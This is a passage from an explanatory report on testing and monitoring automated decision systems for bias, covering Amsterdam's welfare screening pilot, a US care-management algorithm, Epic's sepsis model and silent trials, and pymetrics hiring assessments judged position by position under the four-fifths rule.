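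The way caseworkers selected cases may explain why a model trained on their investigations leaned the other way. Suppose problems are equally common in two groups, but caseworkers send investigators 20 people from the first group and only 13 from the second, and investigators find eight problem cases in each. The caseworkers have treated the first group worse, with 12 needless investigations against five. But the stored data label 40% of the first group and 62% of the second "investigation-worthy", so a model trained on them learns to flag the second group more often. The published figures fit this pattern, with caseworkers more often wrong about Dutch applicants and a higher share of problem cases among non-Dutch applicants in what are probably the training data. Real differences in the applications or biased labels could also produce these figures.

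### Reweighting the training data

The project would have ended there if the team had not found a way to reduce the bias. The team used reweighting, which changes how much each stored case counts during training. Among the cases labelled investigation-worthy, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. Among the cases without that label, it did the reverse.

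In an invented example, a dataset holds 100 people with a Western nationality, 40 of them labelled investigation-worthy, and 100 with a non-Western nationality, 60 of them with that label. The developer gives each of the 40 a weight of 1.25 and each of the 60 a weight of 0.83, so that both groups count as 50 investigation-worthy cases. The developer also weights the other cases so that each group still totals 100. Nationality no longer predicts the label in the weighted data, so a model trained without nationality as an input is less likely to rely on features that stand in for it.

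In tests before the pilot, reweighting made the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants almost equal, as the city wanted, and did the same for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. Internal tests also showed a 20% improvement in accuracy over caseworkers. In its Algorithm Register entry for *Researchworthiness*, the city stated that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

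The correction worsened some disparities that the chosen measure did not capture. The gap in the false discovery rate between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially. The team had not tried to correct other biases, and the one against men remained. Full-time parents were already more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and reweighting widened that gap. Lighthouse Reports found this only because it asked for results by parenthood. A city spokesperson later confirmed that the city's own bias analysis had not included whether applicants had children.

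Another gap in the testing was combinations of traits. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, wrote to officials that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women, or migrant women in certain postcodes. The results that the journalists obtained don't show whether the model did this, because they divide applicants in eight ways, such as by gender or Dutch citizenship, but only one at a time.

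### The live pilot

In 2023 the city piloted the model on real applications, from April to August according to city sources, though Lighthouse Reports says the pilot started in June. Çapkurt (2025), in *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering op basis van de AVG*, a legal analysis that draws on the city's final evaluation, describes the pilot. The application form included a notice about the model and an option to opt out, which nobody used. The model scored 1,582 applications and flagged 408 of them, or 26%. For each flagged application, employees went through a six-question checklist before deciding whether to send it to an enforcement specialist. One question asked whether the three features that mattered most to the score clearly indicated a problem. The city meant the checklist to stop staff from simply looking for reasons to agree with the model.

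The bias returned, but mostly against the opposite groups.

| | More often wrongly flagged, by nationality | More often wrongly flagged, by gender |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| Original model, 2021–22 applications | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, before the pilot | About equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The reweighting may have overcorrected for nationality, but it explains the reversal for gender less well, because the team had not adjusted the weights by gender. The pilot was also biased in the same direction as the caseworkers had been earlier. Perhaps something about applications from women and Dutch nationals makes mistakes in screening them more likely, whether by caseworkers or by the model, or perhaps the applicants in 2023 differed from those of previous years.

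Chance is another possible explanation, at least for the gender gap. If half of the 1,582 applicants were women and half of the 408 flags were wrong, a 22% gap would mean about 112 wrongly flagged women and 92 wrongly flagged men. Even if the model treated men and women alike, a difference at least that large would occur in more than one pilot in ten. The real numbers may differ, but this estimate suggests that a pilot of this size could detect only large gaps between groups.

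Comparing the model with caseworkers during the same months would have helped to separate these explanations, but the pilot did not allow this. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the old screening, so the city had no caseworker decisions to compare with the model's. Pulitzer Center says instead that a human would review the same applications. Both accounts could be partly right, since in the procedure described in Çapkurt, employees reviewed applications only after the model had flagged them. These reviews could not serve as an independent baseline because the reviewers already knew the model had flagged the applications. The city could have kept a baseline by leaving a random share of applications to caseworkers alone, or by having some caseworkers screen applications without seeing the flags.

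The missing baseline also makes it harder to tell how well the model found problems. Lighthouse Reports found that the pilot mostly led to more investigations, and that the chance of finding an application worth investigating barely changed from the old process. The city's evaluation, as Çapkurt reports it, concluded that the model selected such applications more effectively than the manual process. openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, also reports better performance and fewer false positives. Because no caseworkers screened applications alongside the model, both sides have to compare it with caseworkers' results from another period. The journalists' conclusion comes from outside the project, which counts in its favour, but neither account gives enough detail to explain the disagreement.

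Lighthouse Reports attributes the excess flags to a threshold that was too low, which is to be expected when half the cases in the training data had a problem. Raising the threshold would have reduced the number of flags but would not necessarily have removed the difference between groups.

### What the journalists could check

European data protection law barred the city from giving the journalists records of individual applicants. The journalists wrote their own tests instead, and city staff ran them on the real data and returned only totals. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes this arrangement as the first of its kind, to the journalists' knowledge. The tests produced counts of right and wrong flags for the training and test data, the 2021–22 applications and the pilot, before and after reweighting.

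The method requires trusting the city, which could have supplied false totals. The journalists saw no sign of this, and their results largely agree with the city's internal reports. They were more concerned that the city could not fully reproduce its own work. It could no longer recreate the original split between training and test cases, and its new figures for the reweighted model differed from its published bias report by more than rounding could explain, although the overall findings were the same. Storing a copy of each split and model version would have prevented this. The uncertainty affects the exact percentages more than the main result, because the city and the journalists agree that the original model was biased against migrants.

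### A successful trial or a bad idea

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project in late November 2023, and the city council agreed in April 2024. The city estimated the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. People involved in the project still disagree about what its failure means.

The tests arguably worked. The trial on recent applications exposed a large bias before it could affect anyone, and the pilot exposed further problems after about 1,600 applications, when the city could still easily withdraw the model. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted to keep testing and refining the model for about a year. Jiahao Chen, a consultant who audits such systems, argues that progress requires trial and error, and asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff.

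De Zwart thinks the city should never have reached the pilot stage. He told officials in November 2023 that the model carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment and that the city had not shown it was useful enough to justify that risk. More fundamentally, he questions whether a government may use data about past behaviour to judge what its citizens will do. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, worried that the careful protocols had obscured political questions, such as what kinds of profiling are justified. The council learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to start.

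The evidence supports the favourable view of the testing, since each stage revealed something the previous one had missed and the city acted on the findings. The evidence is weaker for the claim that no such model could work, because this one had a badly set threshold and went through only one small pilot. However, de Zwart's case doesn't rest only on error rates. If it is wrong to profile welfare applicants at all, a more accurate model would not make it right, and no trial can settle whether it is wrong. A trial can show whether the benefits are large enough to be worth debating, but in Amsterdam that remained in dispute.

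The city's reason for stopping, that it could not rule out bias "with certainty", is harder to defend. Çapkurt objects that nobody ever can, and that the real question is how much bias is acceptable and how to minimise it. The caseworkers could not have met the city's standard either. The city would have had a clearer basis for its decision if it had set a limit before the pilot, such as the largest tolerable gap in false positive share, and worked out how many applications it needed to detect a gap of that size.

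When the city stopped the model, it also returned applicants to a process it had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, regards returning to that process as a decision in its own right, though the city did not treat it as one. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed publication several times.

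## Medical AI: silent trials and monitoring in hospitals

Amsterdam could test its welfare model only against its own investigators' conclusions. Hospitals often have better evidence, because blood tests and later diagnoses give some indication of how ill a patient was, regardless of what a model predicted. In 2019, researchers used such evidence to find a large racial bias in an algorithm that US health systems used to offer patients extra care. Checking the algorithm against the outcome it was trained to predict had revealed almost no problems.

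### A label that hid the bias

Many US health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Because places are expensive, health systems use commercial algorithms to rank patients. Industry estimates suggest that such tools score about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied one of these algorithms at a large academic hospital. It calculated each patient's risk score from a year of insurance claims, without using race. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

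The researchers linked the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients to their health records. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. A count of diagnoses can miss illness in people who rarely see a doctor, so the researchers also looked at test results. Black patients had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes than white patients with the same score.

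To see what this meant for the programme, the researchers simulated swapping patients across the threshold. They compared the white patient just above it with the Black patient just below it, swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic illnesses, and repeated this until the two were equally ill. The share of patients above the 97th percentile who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which no algorithm could know in advance, so the figure measures the size of the bias and is not a forecast of what a better algorithm would achieve.

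The fault lay in the label, because the developers had trained the algorithm to predict medical costs. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of illnesses, so accurate cost predictions ranked Black patients below equally ill white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower costs, including poorer access to care and lower trust in doctors.

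A standard test for this kind of score is calibration, which asks whether people with the same score have the same outcome on average, whatever their group:

*E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, white]*

Here *R* is the score, *Y* is the outcome and *E* means the average. The result depends on which outcome the tester uses for *Y*.

| Patients with the same score | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
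| Cost, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Cost, in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Chronic illnesses, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The algorithm roughly passes when its predictions are tested against cost, but fails when they are tested against illness. A tester who checked them only against cost, the label it was trained to predict, would have approved it. A model that predicted cost more accurately would have had the same fault.

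Obermeyer and colleagues then trained new models on the same data with different labels. Among the highest-risk 3% of patients, 14.1% were Black when the model predicted cost and 26.7% when it predicted chronic illness. The chronic illness model was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients, since its top 3% accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model. HealthExec reports that retraining the original algorithm on a combination of health and cost reduced the bias by 84%.

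Doctors had corrected very little of it. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, and choosing the patients with the most predicted illness at each score level, 26.9%.

### Epic's sepsis model, hospital by hospital

A model with a good label can still fail in some places. The best-documented case is a model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records, released it in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold.

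Studies of Epic's sepsis prediction model usually report its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect model scores 1. Epic's fact sheet gave a range of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers reported an AUROC of 0.63 from a test on nearly 40,000 hospital stays. At the threshold they examined, the model missed 67% of sepsis cases, and 88% of its alerts were wrong.

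Part of the disagreement was again about the label, because Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes. One of the researchers says in Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but its definition was imprecise and of little clinical use. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so a score could rise because a doctor had already begun treatment. When a later study removed the predictions made after treatment started, the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing.

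The model's performance also varied by hospital, which the vendor's average could not show. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis and at those where more patients had cancer or several illnesses.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own records. The company reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 visits to four health systems. They set the alert threshold at each system so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases they counted.

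| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold score needed | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False discovery rate | 87% | 74% | 75% | 80% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

This time the vendor's figures broadly held, and the new version outperformed the old one at every site. Local testing was still necessary, because Michigan would have missed more than the intended 40% of cases if it had copied Emory's threshold of 37. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but four in five of its alerts were false alarms because so few of its patients had sepsis.

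The last row of the table affects Michigan's result. On Epic's advice, Wong and colleagues left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count yet, because early scores without one are unreliable. If those patients count as missed, the share of Michigan's sepsis cases that the model caught in time falls from 60% to about 42% (0.60 × 0.699).

The results also depend on whether evaluators count hospital visits or individual scores. The figures above treat each visit as one prediction, although the model may score a patient hundreds of times. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* criticises studies that rely on one figure per patient. Wong and colleagues judged each score by whether sepsis followed within 12 hours. By that measure, staff would have had to assess or silence 21 to 35 alerts to catch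 one case.

These hospitals were already using the model, which complicates the results. An alert may prompt a doctor to order antibiotics and cultures, and those orders are part of the definition of sepsis that the researchers used. A false alarm could therefore help get a patient counted as having sepsis, which would make the alert look correct. Sepsis rates didn't change noticeably after the switch to the new version, which suggests the effect was small. The researchers would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts. In August 2025, Epic reported that more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version, while 95 had moved to the second.

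### Running a silent trial

Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system, tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model before deciding whether to use it (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026, *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*). The team matched each model input to the corresponding field in its own records, then trained the model on about 250,000 visits from early 2023. From March to August 2024 the model scored every adult patient in nine hospitals, and the system stored the scores where clinicians couldn't see them. The team didn't change the model during that time, since the results would otherwise mix different versions. *STEP* (2026), which presents software for silent trials in pathology, also includes a frozen model in its definition of a silent trial.

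Using three definitions of sepsis, the team then calculated who had it, checked the calculation by reading 35 patient records, and compared the results with the stored scores. The 198,494 visits contained 5,832 cases under the definition common in research (AUROC 0.89), 3,881 under one for public health surveillance (0.85) and 2,366 under one for hospital quality reporting (0.94). Under the research definition, at the threshold that best balanced misses against false alarms, the model flagged 21% of visits and missed 18% of cases, and 89% of its flags were wrong.

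The model's overall AUROC was 0.89, but it was only 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. About two-thirds of all visits ended with the patient going home from the emergency department, and hardly any of those patients had sepsis. Much of the overall score probably came from ranking them below admitted patients, which doesn't help staff find sepsis on a ward. The same effect makes the results by race hard to interpret. The AUROC was 0.92 for Black patients and 0.88 for white patients, but a group in which more people go home will tend to have a higher AUROC even if the model is no better at finding sepsis among its sickest members. Miss rates at the alert threshold, split by both race and type of visit, would be more informative.

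A silent trial can also stop a bad release. Kwong and colleagues ran one for a model that predicts obstruction from kidney ultrasounds. Its AUROC fell from 0.90 on stored scans to 0.50 on live ones, which is no better than guessing. The team found and corrected the causes, and performance recovered. No patient received worse care in the meantime. But the trial shared a weakness with the care-management algorithm. The trial's label recorded whether a patient had surgery, which depends partly on the surgeon's judgment and the patient's preferences, so a silent trial would repeat any bias in who gets an operation.

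Silent trials are becoming more common. A review cited in *STEP* found 75 silent evaluations of medical AI in 16 countries. Few of them are likely to settle questions about small groups. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports a six-month silent trial at a London children's hospital that covered 1,052 admissions. A group making up 5% of admissions would have accounted for about 53 of them, or nine a month.

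The Collaboration for Translational Artificial Intelligence Trials (CANAIRI) is an international consortium that promotes silent trials. Its commentary *Artificial intelligence in context* lists local fairness assessments and patient engagement among the uses of silent trials that remain underdeveloped.

### Repeated tests and false alarms

Each of the monitoring tests that Dolin and colleagues propose, described earlier, usually has a 5% risk of a false alarm, which is tolerable for one test. But a hospital that runs a separate test on each month's data has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.95¹²), even if the model hasn't changed. If it tests five subgroups every month, the chance is about 95%, assuming the tests are independent. Staff who receive repeated false alarms will learn to ignore the alarms.

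The hospital could make each of those 60 tests stricter, with a false alarm risk of 0.05 ÷ 60, or about 0.08%, but it would then miss many real declines. Dolin and colleagues point to sequential methods, including some based on "e-values", which let people check the data as often as they like. One simple version works like a running bet against the model.

Suppose a hospital accepts a miss rate (the false negative rate) of 10% but wants to know if it has risen to 15%. It starts with a score of 1 and updates it after every confirmed case of sepsis:

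- if the model missed the case, multiply the score by 0.15 ÷ 0.10 = 1.5
- if the model caught it, multiply the score by 0.85 ÷ 0.90 = 0.944

The alarm sounds when the score reaches 20. If the true miss rate is 10%, the average multiplier is 1 (0.10 × 1.5 + 0.90 × 0.944), so the score does not tend to grow. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most one in 20, however often staff check it. If the miss rate rises to 15%, the alarm takes about 250 confirmed cases on average to sound. If a fault raises the miss rate to 30%, it takes about 40. A hospital can monitor five subgroups with the same overall risk of a false alarm by keeping a score for each and raising the alarm level to 100, but each alarm will then take longer to sound.

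This works only if the hospital learns the outcomes. Late outcomes delay the alarm. They also distort the score if staff confirm missed cases later than caught ones, because the early data will contain too few misses. The hospital never learns some outcomes. Wong and colleagues counted patients as having sepsis only if they eventually received cultures and antibiotics. If both the model and the doctors miss a case, the record will list that patient as not having sepsis. A group whose illness doctors often overlook could therefore appear to have a low miss rate. As with the unflagged benefit claims, the remedy is to check a random sample of the patients nobody flagged.

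### How many patients a subgroup test needs

Comparing two groups takes more data than most hospitals have. Suppose the model misses 10% of cases in one group and 15% in another. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of true cases needed in each group is

*n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.125 × 0.875) + 0.842 × √(0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85)]² ÷ 0.05² ≈ 686*

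The figure 1.96 comes from the significance level, 0.842 comes from the 80% chance of detection, and 0.125 is the average of the two miss rates. Only patients who have the condition count. If 4% of patients have it and the smaller group is 5% of patients, two in every thousand patients are in the smaller group and have the condition, so the hospital needs about 343,000 patients. Comparing the smaller group with everybody else, instead of with an equal number of people, reduces this to about 336 cases in the smaller group, or 168,000 patients, if the smaller group has the higher miss rate.

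Such numbers are hard to reach even in the largest studies. The nine hospitals studied by Dutta and colleagues recorded 4,520 sepsis cases among white patients, 495 among Black patients, 209 among Asian patients and 36 among those whose race was multiracial or "other". Wong and colleagues found no major differences in performance by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond those explained by how common sepsis was. That is reassuring for the large groups, but in Oregon only 53 Black patients had sepsis. With a miss rate of about 40%, a comparison of Black and white patients there would have had less than an 80% chance of detecting a gap smaller than about 19 percentage points.

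The problem is worse in a small pilot. In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards up to the 500th, and then checks a weekly sample. If ten of the first 100 patients belong to one group and the physician finds no errors among them, the result rules out only error rates above 26% for that group, with 95% confidence. This is because, at a true error rate of 26%, the chance of seeing no errors in ten patients is 0.74¹⁰, or about 5%. If the system were wrong for one patient in ten, there would still be a 35% chance of seeing no errors in that group.

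| Patients checked, with no errors found | Highest error rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

Reviewing every prescription protects those first 100 patients if the physician notices the errors. But those reviews are weak evidence that oversight can safely be loosened for everyone. Utah could strengthen the evidence by requiring a minimum number of reviewed patients in each group before each reduction in oversight, instead of counting patients overall.

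### Finding groups that nobody named

All these tests assume that someone has chosen the groups. The people a model fails may share something no one thought to record, such as a medical device visible on their scans. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) searched for such groups automatically. They trained a model to detect enlarged hearts in a collection of 223,228 chest X-rays. They then used its predictions, together with visual features from a second, general-purpose model, to sort the test images into 15 clusters of similar cases.

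The model detected between 39% and 60% of enlarged hearts in the usual groups, defined by recorded traits such as age, race and the angle of the X-ray, but between 10% and 98% in the clusters. The lowest rate was in a cluster made up largely of men with a high body mass index. The model also performed poorly in a cluster containing many images with pacemakers, which a standard audit by age, sex and race would not have revealed.

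Some of this spread is an artefact of the method. The sorting used the model's own predictions, so it could group images together because the model had labelled them positive. Such a cluster will have few misses and many false alarms, whatever else its images have in common. In the most extreme cluster, the model caught 98% of enlarged hearts but also wrongly flagged 98% of healthy ones. AUROC is less sensitive to this effect, and by that measure only this cluster differed significantly from the rest. In several clusters, the images also shared no recognisable trait. A hospital should therefore treat a discovered group as a lead, work out what its members share, and test the model on new patients with that trait. Testing on the same images would only confirm a pattern that the search had selected for being extreme.

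### US rules, and what small hospitals can afford

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical AI that legally counts as a device, and can approve some planned software changes in advance. Dolin and colleagues write that the FDA's guidelines emphasise continued evaluation after release, including prospective and statistically valid performance monitoring. But they cite a review that found only 9% of AI-based tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after release. Bissoto and colleagues cite a review of approved devices in which fewer than 4% came with information on race or ethnicity and fewer than 19% with results by age.

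In September 2025, the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in use. It asked which measures to track, what should trigger a closer look and how to respond when performance declines. These are the right questions, but the request doesn't require anyone to monitor devices. Manufacturers must already report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, but a gradual rise in missed cases among one group of patients is unlikely to appear in these reports, because each miss looks like an ordinary clinical error.

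A serious objection to a stronger duty to monitor is that many small hospitals could not pay for it. Kwong and colleagues write that a silent trial requires AI expertise, data storage, enough patients and a clinician who can secure funding. Continuous monitoring needs most of these permanently. Money alone would not solve the problem, because small hospitals also have too few patients for some comparisons. Two of the hospitals in Dutta and colleagues' study were critical access hospitals, a US category for small, mostly rural hospitals. Together they recorded 102 sepsis cases in five and a half months. If 5% of those patients belonged to one group, the two hospitals would need about 30 years to collect the 336 cases from that group needed for the comparison described above.

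Small hospitals could still detect a serious failure. At that rate of cases, the running score would take a little over two months to show a jump in the overall miss rate from 10% to 30%. Updating the score takes one multiplication per case, although someone has to confirm the outcomes. Small hospitals could reasonably set their own alert threshold and watch for large failures, while vendors or groups of hospitals pay for comparisons between subgroups. The four health systems in Wong and colleagues showed that this kind of collaboration is feasible, since each analysed its own records in the same way and shared only the results. However, the combined figures will probably not reveal a model that fails one group at a single small hospital, perhaps because of how that hospital records its data.

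## Hiring software whose average hid differences between jobs

Combined figures can hide a failure at one employer, as they can at one hospital. Between December 2018 and December 2022, the company pymetrics screened 4,197,168 job applications from 3,372,132 people, for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Across all the applications, its software recommended Black and white applicants at rates close enough to pass the usual US test for hiring tools. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) applied the same test to each position separately. About one in ten of the positions with enough data failed it for Black applicants.

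### Games, models and access to the records

Applicants played 12 or 16 online games for pymetrics instead of submitting a résumé. The games were designed to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed, trust and planning. For each client, the company trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 people who already did the job for that employer from those of random profiles in the pymetrics database. The model gave every applicant a score between 0 and 1, and pymetrics recommended anyone who scored above 0.5. On average, it recommended 58.2% of the applicants for a position.

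Employers made the final decision, and Bommasani and colleagues do not know how employers used the recommendations. The researchers treat a missing recommendation as a rejection because the average position attracted 2,404 applications, far more than recruiters could read.

The training data labels people by whether they already work for the employer, not by how well they do the job. A model trained on it can reproduce whatever shaped the employer's past hiring, and the employer also chose which employees to use as examples. The researchers had no data on job performance, so they could compare selection rates but could not tell how many suitable people the software had rejected.

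pymetrics had tried to prevent bias. In a study that the company funded, outside researchers inspected seven of its models and found that developers had constrained them during training to avoid large gaps between groups. Such a constraint works on the data available at the time. The people who later apply for a particular job may play the games differently, which is one possible reason why some models failed in use, although nobody has tested it.

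Vendors rarely let outsiders see such records. Bommasani and colleagues obtained them under an agreement published with the study. pymetrics could review a draft for 30 days and remove confidential company information, but it could not edit or block the findings. If the findings were negative, it could start correcting the problem and have the paper mention those efforts. The researchers analysed the records themselves, whereas the journalists in Amsterdam had to rely on city staff to run their tests. But the researchers may not share the data, and their access ended on 31 December 2025, so anyone who wants to check the results needs a new agreement.

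### The four-fifths rule, position by position

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces US employment discrimination law, uses the four-fifths threshold mentioned earlier to look for adverse impact. Bommasani and colleagues count a position as showing adverse impact against a group only if two conditions hold. The impact ratio must be below 0.8, which makes the gap large enough to matter in practice. The gap must also be statistically significant, which means that *z* is at least 1.96 in

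*z = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]*

Here *s₁* and *s₂* are the selection rates of the most-selected group and the group of interest, *n₁* and *n₂* are their numbers of applicants, and *p* is the selection rate of the two groups combined.

Suppose a model recommends 240 of 400 white applicants (60%) and 45 of 100 Black applicants (45%). The impact ratio is 0.75 and *z* is 2.7, so the position shows adverse impact. If only 40 Black people had applied and the model had recommended 18 of them, the ratio would still be 0.75, but *z* would be 1.8. The position would pass, because a gap of that size could be due to chance in so small a group.

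Hundreds of tests would produce some failures by chance, so the researchers applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which makes the test stricter so that, on average, no more than 5% of the failures are false alarms. They also left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race.

| | Black | Asian | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, all positions pooled | 52.5% | 53.3% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
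| Impact ratio from the pooled rates | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Positions tested | 772 | 883 | 748 | 877 |
| Positions failing, before correction | 136 (17.6%) | 75 (8.5%) | 46 (6.1%) | 17 (1.9%) |
| Positions failing, after correction | 82 (10.6%) | 47 (5.3%) | 6 (0.8%) | 4 (0.5%) |
| Share of the group's applications that went to failing positions | 25.87% | 14.74% | 1.56% | 0.82% |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to a failing position | 30.70% | 18.53% | 2.03% | 1.09% |

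The pooled rates pass comfortably, as they did in an earlier analysis by pymetrics' own researchers. The separate tests show adverse impact against Black applicants at 82 positions. If the software had recommended every group at those positions as often as the group it recommended most often, another 11,513 applications from Black people would have gone forward. The equivalent figure for Asian applicants is 29,320.

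The last two rows of the table are easy to confuse, but they differ because one person can send several applications. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' own summary, describes the 26% as a share of Black applicants, but it is a share of their applications. Both shares are much higher than the 10.6% of positions that failed, partly because a gap of a given size is more likely to reach statistical significance at a position with many applicants.

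Even after the correction, the test exaggerates gaps because it compares each group with whichever group had the highest selection rate at that position, and that group may have come top partly by luck. But this also affects the results for white applicants, and only four positions failed for them, so luck is a poor explanation for the 82. The problem is greater when the researchers divide applicants by both race and gender, because more groups could come top by chance. In that analysis, 44% of applications from Black women and 35% of those from Black men went to positions that failed for their group, though some of the increase over 26% may come from the finer division itself.

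Race was missing for about 60% of applicants. Employers decided whether pymetrics could ask about it, so the gaps are not random. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they undercounted both the failing positions and the people affected. That is reasonable for the totals, but the percentages could be too high or too low, because employers who allowed the question may differ from those who did not.

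Failing the rule also does not make a position unlawful. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) notes that the EEOC has called it "merely a rule of thumb". Adverse impact can justify an investigation, where it matters whether another procedure would have met the same business need with less harm. The researchers could not tell whether such a procedure existed. A 2025 executive order by President Trump also put the whole legal theory of disparate impact under scrutiny.

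Stanford HAI wrote in its summary of the study that such tools "increase racial bias", but the researchers did not compare the software's recommendations with what the same employers' recruiters would have done. The nearest comparison they offer is an experiment by the economists Kline, Rose and Walters, who sent made-up résumés to large US companies and found discrimination against distinctively Black names at 7% of positions. That experiment measured employers' replies to equally qualified fictional applicants for entry-level jobs, so the two studies' percentages can't show whether software or recruiters are more biased.

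### How pooling hides a gap, or creates one

In an invented example, one vendor screens applicants for a driving job and an accounting job.

| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio of the less-selected group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving job | 350 of 500 (70%) | 250 of 500 (50%) | 0.71 (white) |
| Accounting job | 250 of 500 (50%) | 350 of 500 (70%) | 0.71 (Black) |
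| Both jobs pooled | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 1.00 |

Each job fails the four-fifths rule, with a *z* of about 6.5, but the pooled figures show no difference. A better chance at a driving job does not help a Black accountant.

Opposite gaps probably did not cancel out so neatly at pymetrics, because white applicants rarely fared much worse than others. Dilution by the positions that passed explains more of the result. At the 82 failing positions, the software recommended Black applicants about 29 percentage points less often than the most-selected group, a shortfall of 11,513 recommendations over 39,986 applications. Spread over all applications from Black people, including those to positions that passed, that shortfall comes to only 7.4 points. To fail the test, the pooled selection rate for Black applicants would have had to drop from 52.5% to below 46.6%, which is four-fifths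 of the white rate.

Pooling jobs can also raise a false alarm. Suppose 80% of applicants are accepted for one job and 40% for another, regardless of group. If 80 of the 100 people in group A apply for the first job and the other 20 apply for the second, while group B does the reverse, the pooled selection rates are 72% for group A and 48% for group B. The impact ratio is 0.67, even though both groups have the same acceptance rate within each job.

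Testing each position avoids both errors and matches the US guidelines, which apply the rule job by job. But only 772 of the 1,746 positions had enough applicants of known race to test for adverse impact against Black people. A vendor could compromise by pooling similar jobs, but in this study that still hid most of the problem. The impact ratio for Black applicants to computing and mathematical jobs was 0.81, just above the threshold, although 8 of the 48 positions in that field failed after correction. Architecture and engineering was the only field whose overall ratio fell below 0.8, and it did so for both Black and Asian applicants.

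### Rejected by every employer

Poor results on pymetrics' games could hurt an applicant's chances with more than one employer. The company stored the results and reused them for any application in the following 330 days, and 12 of the games were the same for every position. In 42 cases, positions at different companies used the same model, so someone who applied to two of them would receive the same score for both. Few people did so. Applicants to more than one company were more often scored by different models that gave similar weight to the same results.

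Some people will be rejected everywhere even if employers judge them independently. If the positions someone applies to have selection rates *s₁*, *s₂* and so on up to *sₖ*, the chance of this is

*(1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − sₖ)*

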